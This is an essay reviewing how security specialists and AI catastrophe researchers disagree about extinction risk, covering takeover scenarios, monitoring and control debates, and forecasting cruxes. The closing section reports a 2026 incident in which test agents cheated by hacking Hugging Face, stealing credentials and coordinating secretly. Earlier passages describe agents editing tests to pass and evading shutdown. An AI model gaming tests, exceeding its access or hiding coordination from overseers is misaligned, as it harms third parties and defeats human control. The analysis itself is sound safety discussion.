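Institutions could also use AI to respond to new dangers as they appear. Nielsen calls this the best sceptical reply, and answers that it works only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to keep up. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Experts can badly underestimate a new weapon, but we can't infer from one mistake how often such surprises happen. Nielsen's comparison of AI to matches also leaves out AI's potential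 defensive uses, such as helping to design vaccines or find software faults before attackers do.

Nielsen believes people's intuitions about a vulnerable world depend heavily on their expertise. He lists computer security, biology, chemistry and physics among the fields whose members can better judge how seriously to take such scenarios. He offers no survey evidence for this. If he is right about expertise, some computer security researchers might worry more about extinction than other AI researchers do, though for reasons that have little to do with rogue AI.

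### One decisive event or many smaller ones

Most accounts of extinction from AI describe a sudden takeover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

In a decisive catastrophe, a single superintelligence gains influence over nearly every important system, and each gain makes the next one easier. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each damage a limited part of society. Damage in one part makes the others more fragile, so institutions gradually lose the ability to correct what has gone wrong.

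Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, household devices have become easy targets for criminals, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots spread, distrustful countries fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

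Under the accumulative hypothesis, a security-focused researcher could reach a much higher estimate without assuming superintelligence. Past cyberattacks happened in societies that could restore power, pay for repairs and trust most official announcements. If an attack has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a collapse under those conditions, it might have a one in 20 chance in the world of 2040 that Kasirzadeh describes. A forecaster who relied on past attacks would miss this change because the attack would look familiar.

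Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic also shows that countries can survive a worldwide shock, and the same connections that spread the disease helped them share research and vaccines. Grey and Segerie note that earlier work put an extremely low probability on civilisation collapsing and never recovering. The accumulative hypothesis therefore explains more convincingly how AI could contribute to terrible suffering than how it could lead to extinction.

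Her story also depends on a successful attack on the power grids of three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. Under the general hypothesis, even a modest shock could bring down a weakened one. A security specialist would want to know who could carry out such a large attack, and why the operators couldn't restore power.

Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic, and that governments should monitor different sectors for signs that harms are reinforcing one another. That is a reasonable argument for monitoring, but it doesn't help much in estimating a probability, because she leaves it to other work to define how much accumulated damage would count as the point of no return.

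### Three questions about the case for extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares argue for the decisive hypothesis in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the law and security publication Lawfare, Kraus (2025) replies that their case depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds superintelligence.

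On alignment, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training can give an AI system goals nobody intended, much as evolution favoured survival and reproduction but left people with a craving for ice cream. They compare aligning AI to building space probes, whose faults may appear only after launch, and nuclear reactors, where a reaction can escalate faster than people can respond. They also compare it to computer security, as Yudkowsky had done in MIRI's dialogue. Kraus objects that analogies can mislead. AI developers can pause training, test the results and make changes, which no one could do with evolution.

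AI might also help people work out how to align a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think that any system able to do this would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell which of its proposals were right. Kraus accepts that this is a serious difficulty but finds it hard to rule out systems that are both capable enough to be useful and safe enough to use.

Whether a misaligned AI would win is the question closest to ordinary security work. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. In their story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, and that each step gives defenders a chance to stop it. AI companies could protect their models better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models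 could monitor a more capable one for signs of malice.

Other powerful AI systems might also oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those systems on their side, and that the systems might cooperate with each other instead. If the monitors were trained with the same methods as the system they watch, a fault in those methods could affect all of them, and the safeguards could again fail together.

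Kraus thinks the story is weakest on what happens before superintelligence. In it, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its developers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz reported, but Europe already had an AI law by then. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that after an OpenAI model broke out of a test, a congressional subcommittee asked the company for a briefing in August 2026 and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. These responses support Kraus's argument that society wouldn't simply ignore the danger, but they aren't necessarily strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks".

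They also expect safety methods that work on weaker systems to fail on the first system able to kill everyone, because no one can test that system safely. Kraus asks why that system should differ so sharply from the ones before it. If AI improves in small steps, each generation could help make the next one safer. If its abilities jump suddenly, as intelligence did between chimpanzees and humans, people may get little useful practice. Security researchers who are used to fixing each version of a product after attackers find its faults may be assuming small steps without saying so.

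These open questions count against both very high and very low estimates. Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. If extinction requires three steps, in which alignment fails, earlier responses are inadequate and the AI wins, each step would need a probability of about 99.8% to reach that figure, even if superintelligence were certain to be built. Someone who gave each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would reach 12.5%. That estimate isn't neutral, because splitting the same story into six steps at 50% each would give 1.6%. But anyone who expects superintelligence and puts extinction below 1% must give at least one of the three steps a probability under about 22%, and should be able to say which one and why.

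## What have security specialists and catastrophe researchers said to each other?

Some security specialists have explained publicly where they think the case for extinction fails, and catastrophe-focused researchers have answered a few of them. In most of these exchanges, people trace the disagreement to how capable AI will become and whether anyone will have time to react. Only one of the specialists discussed here, Thomas Dullien, attributes the disagreement to the other side's background.

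### Bruce Schneier and the extinction statement

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bruce Schneier, the cryptographer who had written about the security mindset, signed it. Within days, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction.

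He had read the sentence as a comparison. He thought AI belonged "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that spending as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", and decided he should learn not to sign group statements. A signature on that statement is therefore poor evidence of the signer's risk estimate.

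Schneier's reasons mostly concerned timing. He agreed with Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who had written that most signatories probably thought runaway AI was far off and would require an unforeseeable scientific advance. If so, they argued, more urgent harms deserved more weight. Schneier quoted his own 2018 book, in which he expected to see any new security risks "coming long before they get here", because less capable and less hostile machines would arrive first. He did worry about AI and robots that act directly on the physical world, and about "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same kind.

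Two years later he endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He called it "sober but highly readable", described the risks of AI as "very real", and said both sceptics and believers need to understand its arguments. He didn't say the arguments were right or mention extinction. The endorsement is consistent with his 2023 view, so it doesn't show that he changed his mind.

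Schneier's view of what AI systems do without human direction has changed more clearly. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), based on his talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, he discusses people hacking AI systems, people using AI to hack other systems, and AI systems hacking on their own. He considers the last of these potentially the most destabilising. When he began writing about it in 2021, he thought it was mostly science fiction, but he now sees it starting to happen.

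*AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) compares AI agents to genies that grant a wish exactly as worded. King Midas got the golden touch he asked for, and it turned his daughter to gold. Similarly, a coding agent told to make software pass its tests might edit the tests. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier describes AI systems as agents that carry out the desires of whoever prompts them, and says the real problem is that people never fully specify what they want.

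This is close to what alignment researchers worry about, because an AI agent can do great harm without hating anyone. The two groups still disagree about what happens after the harm. Raghavan and Schneier point out that laws, unions, courts and public opinion eventually shaped earlier technologies, "usually after significant preventable damage", and they think AI is following the same path. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, nobody would be left to learn from the damage.

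They also favour different policies. After OpenAI models broke out of a test in July 2026, Schneier wrote an article for *Foreign Policy*, listed among his 2026 essays with the subheading "Attempts at control are futile. Policy should now turn to defense." A month earlier, in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), he had called for public funding of open-source models whose origins and biases people can understand. Such funding makes sense if the main danger is a few companies holding too much power, as he and Nathan Sanders have argued, but much less sense if the main danger is that someone, somewhere, builds a superintelligence.

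Schneier's main reason for doubting extinction in 2023 was the time horizon. His 2026 essays are more about the threat model, in which AI causes serious harm without malice and society can still respond.

### Nicholas Carlini's change of mind

Nicholas Carlini spent most of a decade finding ways to attack machine learning systems, for example by altering a photograph of a cat slightly so that a classifier labels it guacamole. In 2019 OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner to discuss the implications of GPT-2, an early language model. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) recalls attending for Google to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did turn out to be harmless, but he now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons, because the model was just too incompetent to hurt anyone and the people he disagreed with had been right to worry about its successors.

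He wrote the essay in March 2025, in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, to set out what would have persuaded him five years earlier. His main argument is that AI removes the limits that human labour places on harm. A criminal may need hours or days of research to write a convincing fraudulent email to one person, so only rich targets are worth the effort. A language model could research every target for a tiny fraction of the cost. A government that wants to watch everyone needs many watchers, any of whom might refuse or talk to the press. Someone who wants to release a new virus probably needs help from people with different skills, and each of them might go to the police. A capable enough model could replace all these people and might never object.

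This argument lets Carlini place present and extreme harms on one scale, according to how capable AI would have to be to cause them. On this scale, what he calls "Doom" is the same worry applied to more capable models. He thought large-scale phishing needed models barely better than those of early 2025, mass surveillance slightly better ones, and mass unemployment much better ones. Models that beat people at almost everything might help one person make a biological weapon, or might themselves take energy that people need to survive or remove humanity as an obstacle.

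Carlini thinks Doom is less likely than the other harms and expects it to come after them. He gives no probability for Doom, but he sees at least a 10% chance that US unemployment will pass 10% within five years if nobody intervenes. His ordering is a good reason to discuss the nearer risks first, but it doesn't help much in estimating the risk of Doom because it only sets an upper limit. It also depends on the assumption that every route to Doom passes through the earlier harms, and an AI system might cause a catastrophe before employers have replaced many workers with AI.

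He acknowledges two ways he could be wrong about starting with nearer risks. AI might go from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks, leaving no time to learn from smaller disasters, though he thinks this is unlikely. He also takes seriously the possibility that the smaller disasters might come slowly and in plain sight while courts and legislatures failed to keep up.

Carlini's *Are large language models worth it?*, published in November 2025, is an extended version of a keynote he gave to language model researchers. He compares AI to a coal-fired power plant. People living beside the plant protest about soot, while people far away protest about climate change. Both groups are right, and they have more in common with each other than with the counter-protesters who deny that coal does any damage.

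Carlini mostly disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, and he finds the extinction story in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, unlikely but coherent. He objects to people who dismiss such arguments as science fiction, because today's language models would have sounded like science fiction five or ten years ago. He thinks researchers' views about which risks are important depend largely on how good they expect AI to become. He would tell people not to work on the more speculative risks if he knew that progress would stop within a year or so, but to focus on them if he knew that AI would be able to do any human task within two years.

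In an early 2025 essay quoted by Willison (2025) in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if language models outperformed experts at most or all economically useful mental tasks within three to five years, or if they had improved only in ordinary ways after five years. Someone that uncertain about capability can't estimate extinction risk very precisely.

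Carlini has come to take extreme risks more seriously, but his research has changed less than his opinions. He now spends about half his time on risks he would once have called science fiction. The examples he gives are measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and stopping jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. Both are security problems with human attackers, which is his field's usual threat model. He says he doesn't know how to do effective research on misalignment and Doom, and encourages people who do to try.

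Carlini works at Anthropic and would gain financially if language models succeed, and he tells readers to bear this in mind. He was already worried when he joined, so the job can't have caused the worry, although the worry may have influenced his choice of employer.

Some researchers who focus on present harms have argued that worrying about extinction is a distraction. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in their book *AI Snake Oil* that the "bugbear of existential risk" shouldn't detract from more immediate harms. Carlini replies that researchers can't easily switch subjects, and that he wants to recruit people who are now making models more capable. He adds that work on either kind of harm currently helps with both. According to Carlini, Kapoor has since said publicly that he regrets the word "detract".

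Carlini accepts that the two kinds of work could conflict later. For example, some people want every computer chip to report its calculations to a government authority, so that nobody can secretly train a dangerous model. He thinks this would be authoritarian unless we were all going to die otherwise, in which case it would be reasonable. If such a conflict arose, people would have to settle their disagreement about how likely catastrophe is, or decide how to act without settling it.

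After Carlini spoke at CRYPTO, a cryptography conference, a cryptographer told him that he just wanted to work on his proofs and asked why he should work on AI safety when his field hadn't created the problem. Carlini admits that he has no great counterargument. The cryptographer could have objected this way whether he thought the risk was high or low. Specialists can stay out of the debate because they consider it someone else's job, so their silence doesn't necessarily mean they think the risk is low.

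### "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027"

Narayanan's early research was in privacy and security. In April 2025 he and Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The same month, the nonprofit AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and others. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. In the worst branch, it fills the countryside with factories and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

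The *AI 2027* team answered the essay point by point in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. These were the main differences.

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| What limits the speed of change? | Testing and learning in the real world, especially where mistakes are costly | Mainly the ability of AI itself, which will rise very fast once AI automates AI research |
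| Who sets the pace of adoption? | Cautious institutions, such as hospitals and regulators | The keenest users, above all AI companies, politicians and the military |
| Can people control AI without aligning it? | Yes, largely through auditing, monitoring and limited access | Only while its abilities are close to human |
| How should governments treat the risk of catastrophic misalignment? | As speculative, by building resilience to many kinds of harm | As a serious possibility that needs preparation now |

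Narayanan and Kapoor reason about control as many security specialists would. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They argue that the best defences against phishing are email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and user training, not restrictions on the model that writes the message. They also want to preserve "least privilege", the rule that a system should have only the access it needs. A model that judges its users' intentions would need a lot of personal information about them, which would break that rule and give attackers more to steal.

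The AI Futures Project's researchers reply with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all adversaries into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and everyone else. In the joke, a good password will stop almost everyone else, but nothing will stop Mossad. The researchers argue that ordinary cybersecurity depends on three assumptions: defenders have some tools they can trust completely, attackers spend less than a state would, and criminals can't overthrow the legal system. None of these would hold against a hostile superintelligence. Spy agencies face adversaries of this kind, so they worry about their staff's loyalty as well as their computers' security, and the equivalent of that loyalty for AI is alignment.

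This is a good argument against relying on filters and monitoring alone, but it makes cybersecurity sound weaker than it is. Some security specialists defend against states and disloyal employees, and least privilege limits what those employees can do. The comparison with Mossad also assumes an adversary far more capable than the one Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, and the two sides would have to resolve that difference before they could agree on a defence.

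The two groups also disagree about whether a P(doom) means anything. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk have no proper foundation, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They call a risk speculative if its true value might be zero and further research could reveal this. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled whether it would. They don't consider nuclear war speculative in this sense, because more observation is unlikely to reveal whether it will happen.

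The AI Futures Project's researchers answer that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. The researchers also recall that in early 2020 many people thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to prepare for. That example shows ignoring a speculative risk can be disastrous, but not how often such warnings come true. The researchers themselves mention a false alarm, the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet.

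Suppose there is a 5% chance that advanced AI carries a 40% risk of catastrophe and a 95% chance that it carries none (the numbers are invented). The overall risk is 2%, and someone who must decide today has as much reason to act as they would if the 2% came from chance alone. The difference is that research could show whether the true risk is zero or 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between these two kinds of uncertainty is therefore a good argument for studying misalignment but a weak one for setting it aside.

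The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. At a workshop in July 2025, Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought together Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland and drafted a joint statement, which Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

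Much of the agreement depends on what both sides call "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. They think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but accept that life would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. None of them expected strong AGI before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, all two to four years later than their estimates when they published *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but they expect people to outperform the best AI systems in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

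They all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Within a year of that forecast, an internal OpenAI system produced its proof about the equations of fluid motion, so both sides underestimated AI if mathematics counts as science.

They also agreed on the need for independent audits of the most advanced AI systems, protection for whistleblowers, and government monitoring for companies secretly using AI to rapidly improve AI. They agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. That last rule closely resembles the security practice Rescorla described.

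Two disagreements remain. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which takes time. The *AI 2027* team expects AI research to speed up dramatically once AI can do it without humans. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that other safeguards would help to manage AI's effects even if alignment is poor, while the *AI 2027* team expects those safeguards to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

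Neither side attributes these disagreements to the other's training. The AI Futures Project's researchers call the biggest one "paradigmatic". They expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, until it can do things that Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. This disagreement is partly about time horizon, but mostly about how capable the adversary in the threat model will be. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

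The AI Futures Project's researchers called Narayanan and Kapoor "75% allies and only 25% opponents", but the two groups still disagree about important policies. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power among more companies and countries. Narayanan and Kapoor might welcome the transparency. But their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, still described AI in June 2026 as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence", and people who don't expect superintelligence have little reason to accept slower research in order to delay it.

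### Thomas Dullien on experiments

Thomas Dullien, a security researcher and mathematician, is much less conciliatory. In *Someone is wrong on the internet (AGI Doom edition)* (2024), he responds to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky described how AI might kill everyone. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI system improves itself, gains an enormous technological lead, and persuades people to do the physical work of making a deadly artificial microbe. Dullien calls this "a fun work of fiction" and compares some beliefs about AI progress to a religion.

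His main argument is that nobody can invent new technology by thought alone. He and another mathematician once tried to make a coin that would reliably land on one side 52% of the time, using pliers and tape. Biased coins are common in textbooks, but they found one extremely hard to make. He concludes that an AI system trained on text will have a poor understanding of the physical world.

Dullien's better example is computer chips. He assumes that Chinese state hackers have stolen every document from the major chipmakers, yet China still couldn't make the most advanced chips. He thinks the missing knowledge is about the manufacturing process, which people learn by doing. Making a wafer of chips also takes at least five to eight weeks, and a more intelligent designer can't do much to shorten that.

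The coin story is less convincing, because Dullien has described the difficulty in writing, and an AI system could learn about it there. AI systems can also direct experiments and read the results. He also doubted that a model trained to predict text could cope with a scientific revolution, which looks like a weaker objection after the mathematical discoveries of 2026. But a mathematical proof doesn't need a laboratory, so his argument about experiments still stands.

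Dullien then applies the argument to conflict. In a war game, any move can fail, and every move gives the opponent an opportunity. An AI system that attacked humanity would have to take risks based on uncertain information, so he expects the conflict to be long and to give people several chances to respond. For example, a plan with ten secret steps has a 35% chance of staying secret if each step has a 90% chance of going unnoticed, and a 90% chance if each step has a 99% chance. Dullien doesn't estimate these probabilities, but his argument requires them to be well below 100%.

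The closest reply to Dullien comes from researchers at the AI Futures Project, although they were answering Narayanan and Kapoor. They note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, whereas some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours. They infer that current AI learns inefficiently from experience and that future AI could learn much faster. An AI system that learned faster might need fewer experiments than Dullien expects, but the experiments themselves wouldn't be any quicker.

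*AI 2027* offers another way around Dullien's objection, a scenario in which the AI system builds its factories before it attacks, while people still think it is on their side. It doesn't need to hide all its experiments, because its owners approve of them. People would still have the chances Dullien describes to notice the danger, but they might mistake the signs for good news. He and the *AI 2027* team therefore differ most on whether people would recognise a hostile AI system before giving it an industrial base.

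Dullien also attributes the disagreement to background. He writes that few people in these discussions seem to have any experience of manufacturing, materials science or even woodworking, and advises readers to build something. He thinks software gives people false confidence because generations of engineers have made computers behave almost exactly as theory predicts. But most security researchers work with software too, so this can't easily explain why they disagree with alignment researchers. Practical experience doesn't guarantee good judgement either, as the virologists' forecasts of the laboratory trial showed.

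## What evidence would change each group's estimate?

People who argue about AI risk seldom say in advance what would change their minds. The 22 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration did so in spring 2023, so we can compare their answers with what has happened since. The AI incidents of 2026 were serious but only partly match the events that either side had said would change its estimate. Most of the sceptics in that study were superforecasters, so their answers are indirect evidence about security researchers.

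### How to measure a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of something larger, in this case the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each to answer and four that took about an hour each. All but one had a deadline of around 2030.

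For each question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and their estimate of existential catastrophe if it did. The organisers then calculated what the estimate should be if the event didn't happen, because the two possibilities have to average out to the person's current estimate:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe | event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe | no event)

The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the study's data, includes the example of a sceptic with the alias Eve, who put the risk of catastrophe at 3%. One question described a future in which at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030 relied on AI, and a cybersecurity breach killed or injured at least 100 people. Eve gave this a 15% chance, but would still put the risk of catastrophe at 3% if it happened. By the formula, Eve's estimate would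 also stay at 3% if it didn't happen, so the question wasn't a crux for Eve.

Someone who puts the risk at 20% might raise her estimate to 30% after an event that has a 15% chance of happening by a given deadline. Futures with the event account for 4.5 of her 20 percentage points (15% × 30%). The other 15.5 points must come from the remaining 85% of futures, so her estimate without the event should be about 18% (15.5 ÷ 85%). She therefore has a 15% chance of rising by ten points and an 85% chance of falling by about 1.8. Weighted by probability, the rise and the fall are 1.5 points each, so they cancel out, and the average size of the change is three points. Anyone who would become more worried after an incident should therefore become slightly less worried if the deadline passes without one.

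Percentage points are a poor measure for very small risks, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the estimate but adds only a tenth of a point. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used a logarithmic measure and compared each question with an imaginary oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. On that scale, the event in the invented example is worth about 1% as much as the oracle's answer.

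The formula also limits how much a sceptic can expect their estimate to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to any event that would raise that estimate to 1%. A sceptic who says that nothing likely to happen by 2030 would change their estimate much may be consistent rather than stubborn.

### What would move each side

The table gives the median answers to some of the questions that mattered most, and to one question about mathematics whose answer is now known. Each figure is the median of a separate set of answers, so the figures in a row may not fit the formula exactly.

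| Event by 2030 | Concerned group: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
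| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 24% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
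| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 18% | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 24% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

Each group's most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Each group probably thought that people whose reasoning it trusts would change their minds only if they had seen good evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were planning to copy their peers. That trust mostly didn't extend to the other side. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't change their estimates at all if those researchers halved theirs. One of them, under the alias Gus, explained that "they seem to think very differently to me".

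Among the other leading cruxes, the concerned group cared most about progress in alignment, dangerous abilities in AI systems and war between major powers, presumably because countries at war would rush AI development and stop cooperating on safety. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop a technology that could kill everyone, and whether AI would seek power in the real world. For example, the median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if an AI system changed the result of a democratic election on its own initiative, but gave this only a 0.3% chance of happening.

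The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether an evaluator such as METR, which assesses whether advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could do three things: plan how to copy itself, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a test. This question would do the most to narrow the disagreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

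Even so, this question would explain little of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues' typical pair was a sceptic called Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael, who put it at 22.9%. Blake would stay close to 0.2% whatever evaluators found. If they found the three abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael would go down to 19.4%, narrowing it to about 19. Given how likely the pair thought each result was, the question would be expected to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point, and most of that would come from the case where evaluators don't find the abilities.

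Several widely debated questions were not cruxes for the median member of either group. These included whether economic growth in the United States would speed up by 2030 and whether a law would require developers to test AI before release. Even four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence would have made no difference. Ume, from the concerned group, thought such behaviour was easy to demonstrate. Gus replied that it would just lead people not to trust AI to act on its own. A laboratory proof of concept may therefore not settle the argument, because one side may already expect the result and the other may think it shows that testing works.

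The groups also started from different defaults. Teshi, a concerned participant, observed that sceptics tend to list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, then multiply the probabilities and get a small chance of extinction. Concerned participants list everything that must go right for humanity to survive, and get a small chance of survival. If an AI company catches a misbehaving system in time, a sceptic can count it as the failure of a step needed for extinction, while a concerned participant can count it as one of the many successes that survival requires.

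People can only roughly predict how evidence will change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues asked twice about two escalating disasters caused by AI, the second of which would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median risk estimate if this happened was 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%, lower than their estimate if the disasters didn't happen. Individual answers in the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Some people may have thought that two disasters would frighten governments into acting, and others that governments would already have lost control.

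Members of the concerned group also misjudged how political developments would affect their estimates. They often said that particular policies would make little difference, but three of them lowered their estimates during the study because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

### Which cruxes 2026 has tested

Only the mathematical question has a fairly clear answer. It covered the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list, and the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid motion and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, both from 2026, each meet the condition. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the sceptics made the better forecast.

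Neither group has much reason to change its risk estimate as a result. The median sceptic expected their estimate to be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant expected 20% instead of 24%. The decrease in the concerned group is surprising, but it comes from ten-minute forecasts by 11 people and may mean nothing. Both groups already thought that AI would very probably surpass people at most mental work this century, so an early sign of that ability wasn't relevant to their disagreement.

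Anthropic's restricted release of its model Claude Mythos in April 2026 is harder to interpret. None of the study's questions covered a company limiting access to its own model, but Rosenberg and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with regulation. New rules might make AI safer, but they might also show that AI had become dangerous enough to need them. Similarly, one person could take the restriction on Mythos as evidence that developers act responsibly, and another could take it as evidence that they are now building models too dangerous to sell freely.

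Limiting who can use a model makes misuse harder and gives defenders time to prepare. It does much less to protect against a model that misbehaves while its own developer is testing it, as happened at OpenAI three months after the restriction.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had been testing several models when they hacked their way out.

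The Decoder reports that the agents were trying to cheat on a test by getting the solutions instead of solving the tasks. Hugging Face found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and OpenAI later said that the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models had carried out the hack.

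For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that agents had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face through an unauthorised shared message board. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's figures that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. People had believed that only one or two agents were involved. At least one agent noticed what another was doing, judged it malicious and decided not to take part.

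Besides OpenAI's incident that summer, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic disclosed others in July and August, and the press reported one involving a model from Moonshot, a Chinese AI company. Incidents at several organisations are harder to blame on one badly designed test.

The attack on Hugging Face is the closest match to the scenario in the study's question about power-seeking. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million, after it displayed power-seeking behaviour. Their list of such behaviours includes autonomous cyberattacks, which OpenAI's agents carried out. But it is unclear from the wording whether stopping the agents would count as disabling the system, or whether OpenAI would have to withdraw the underlying model.

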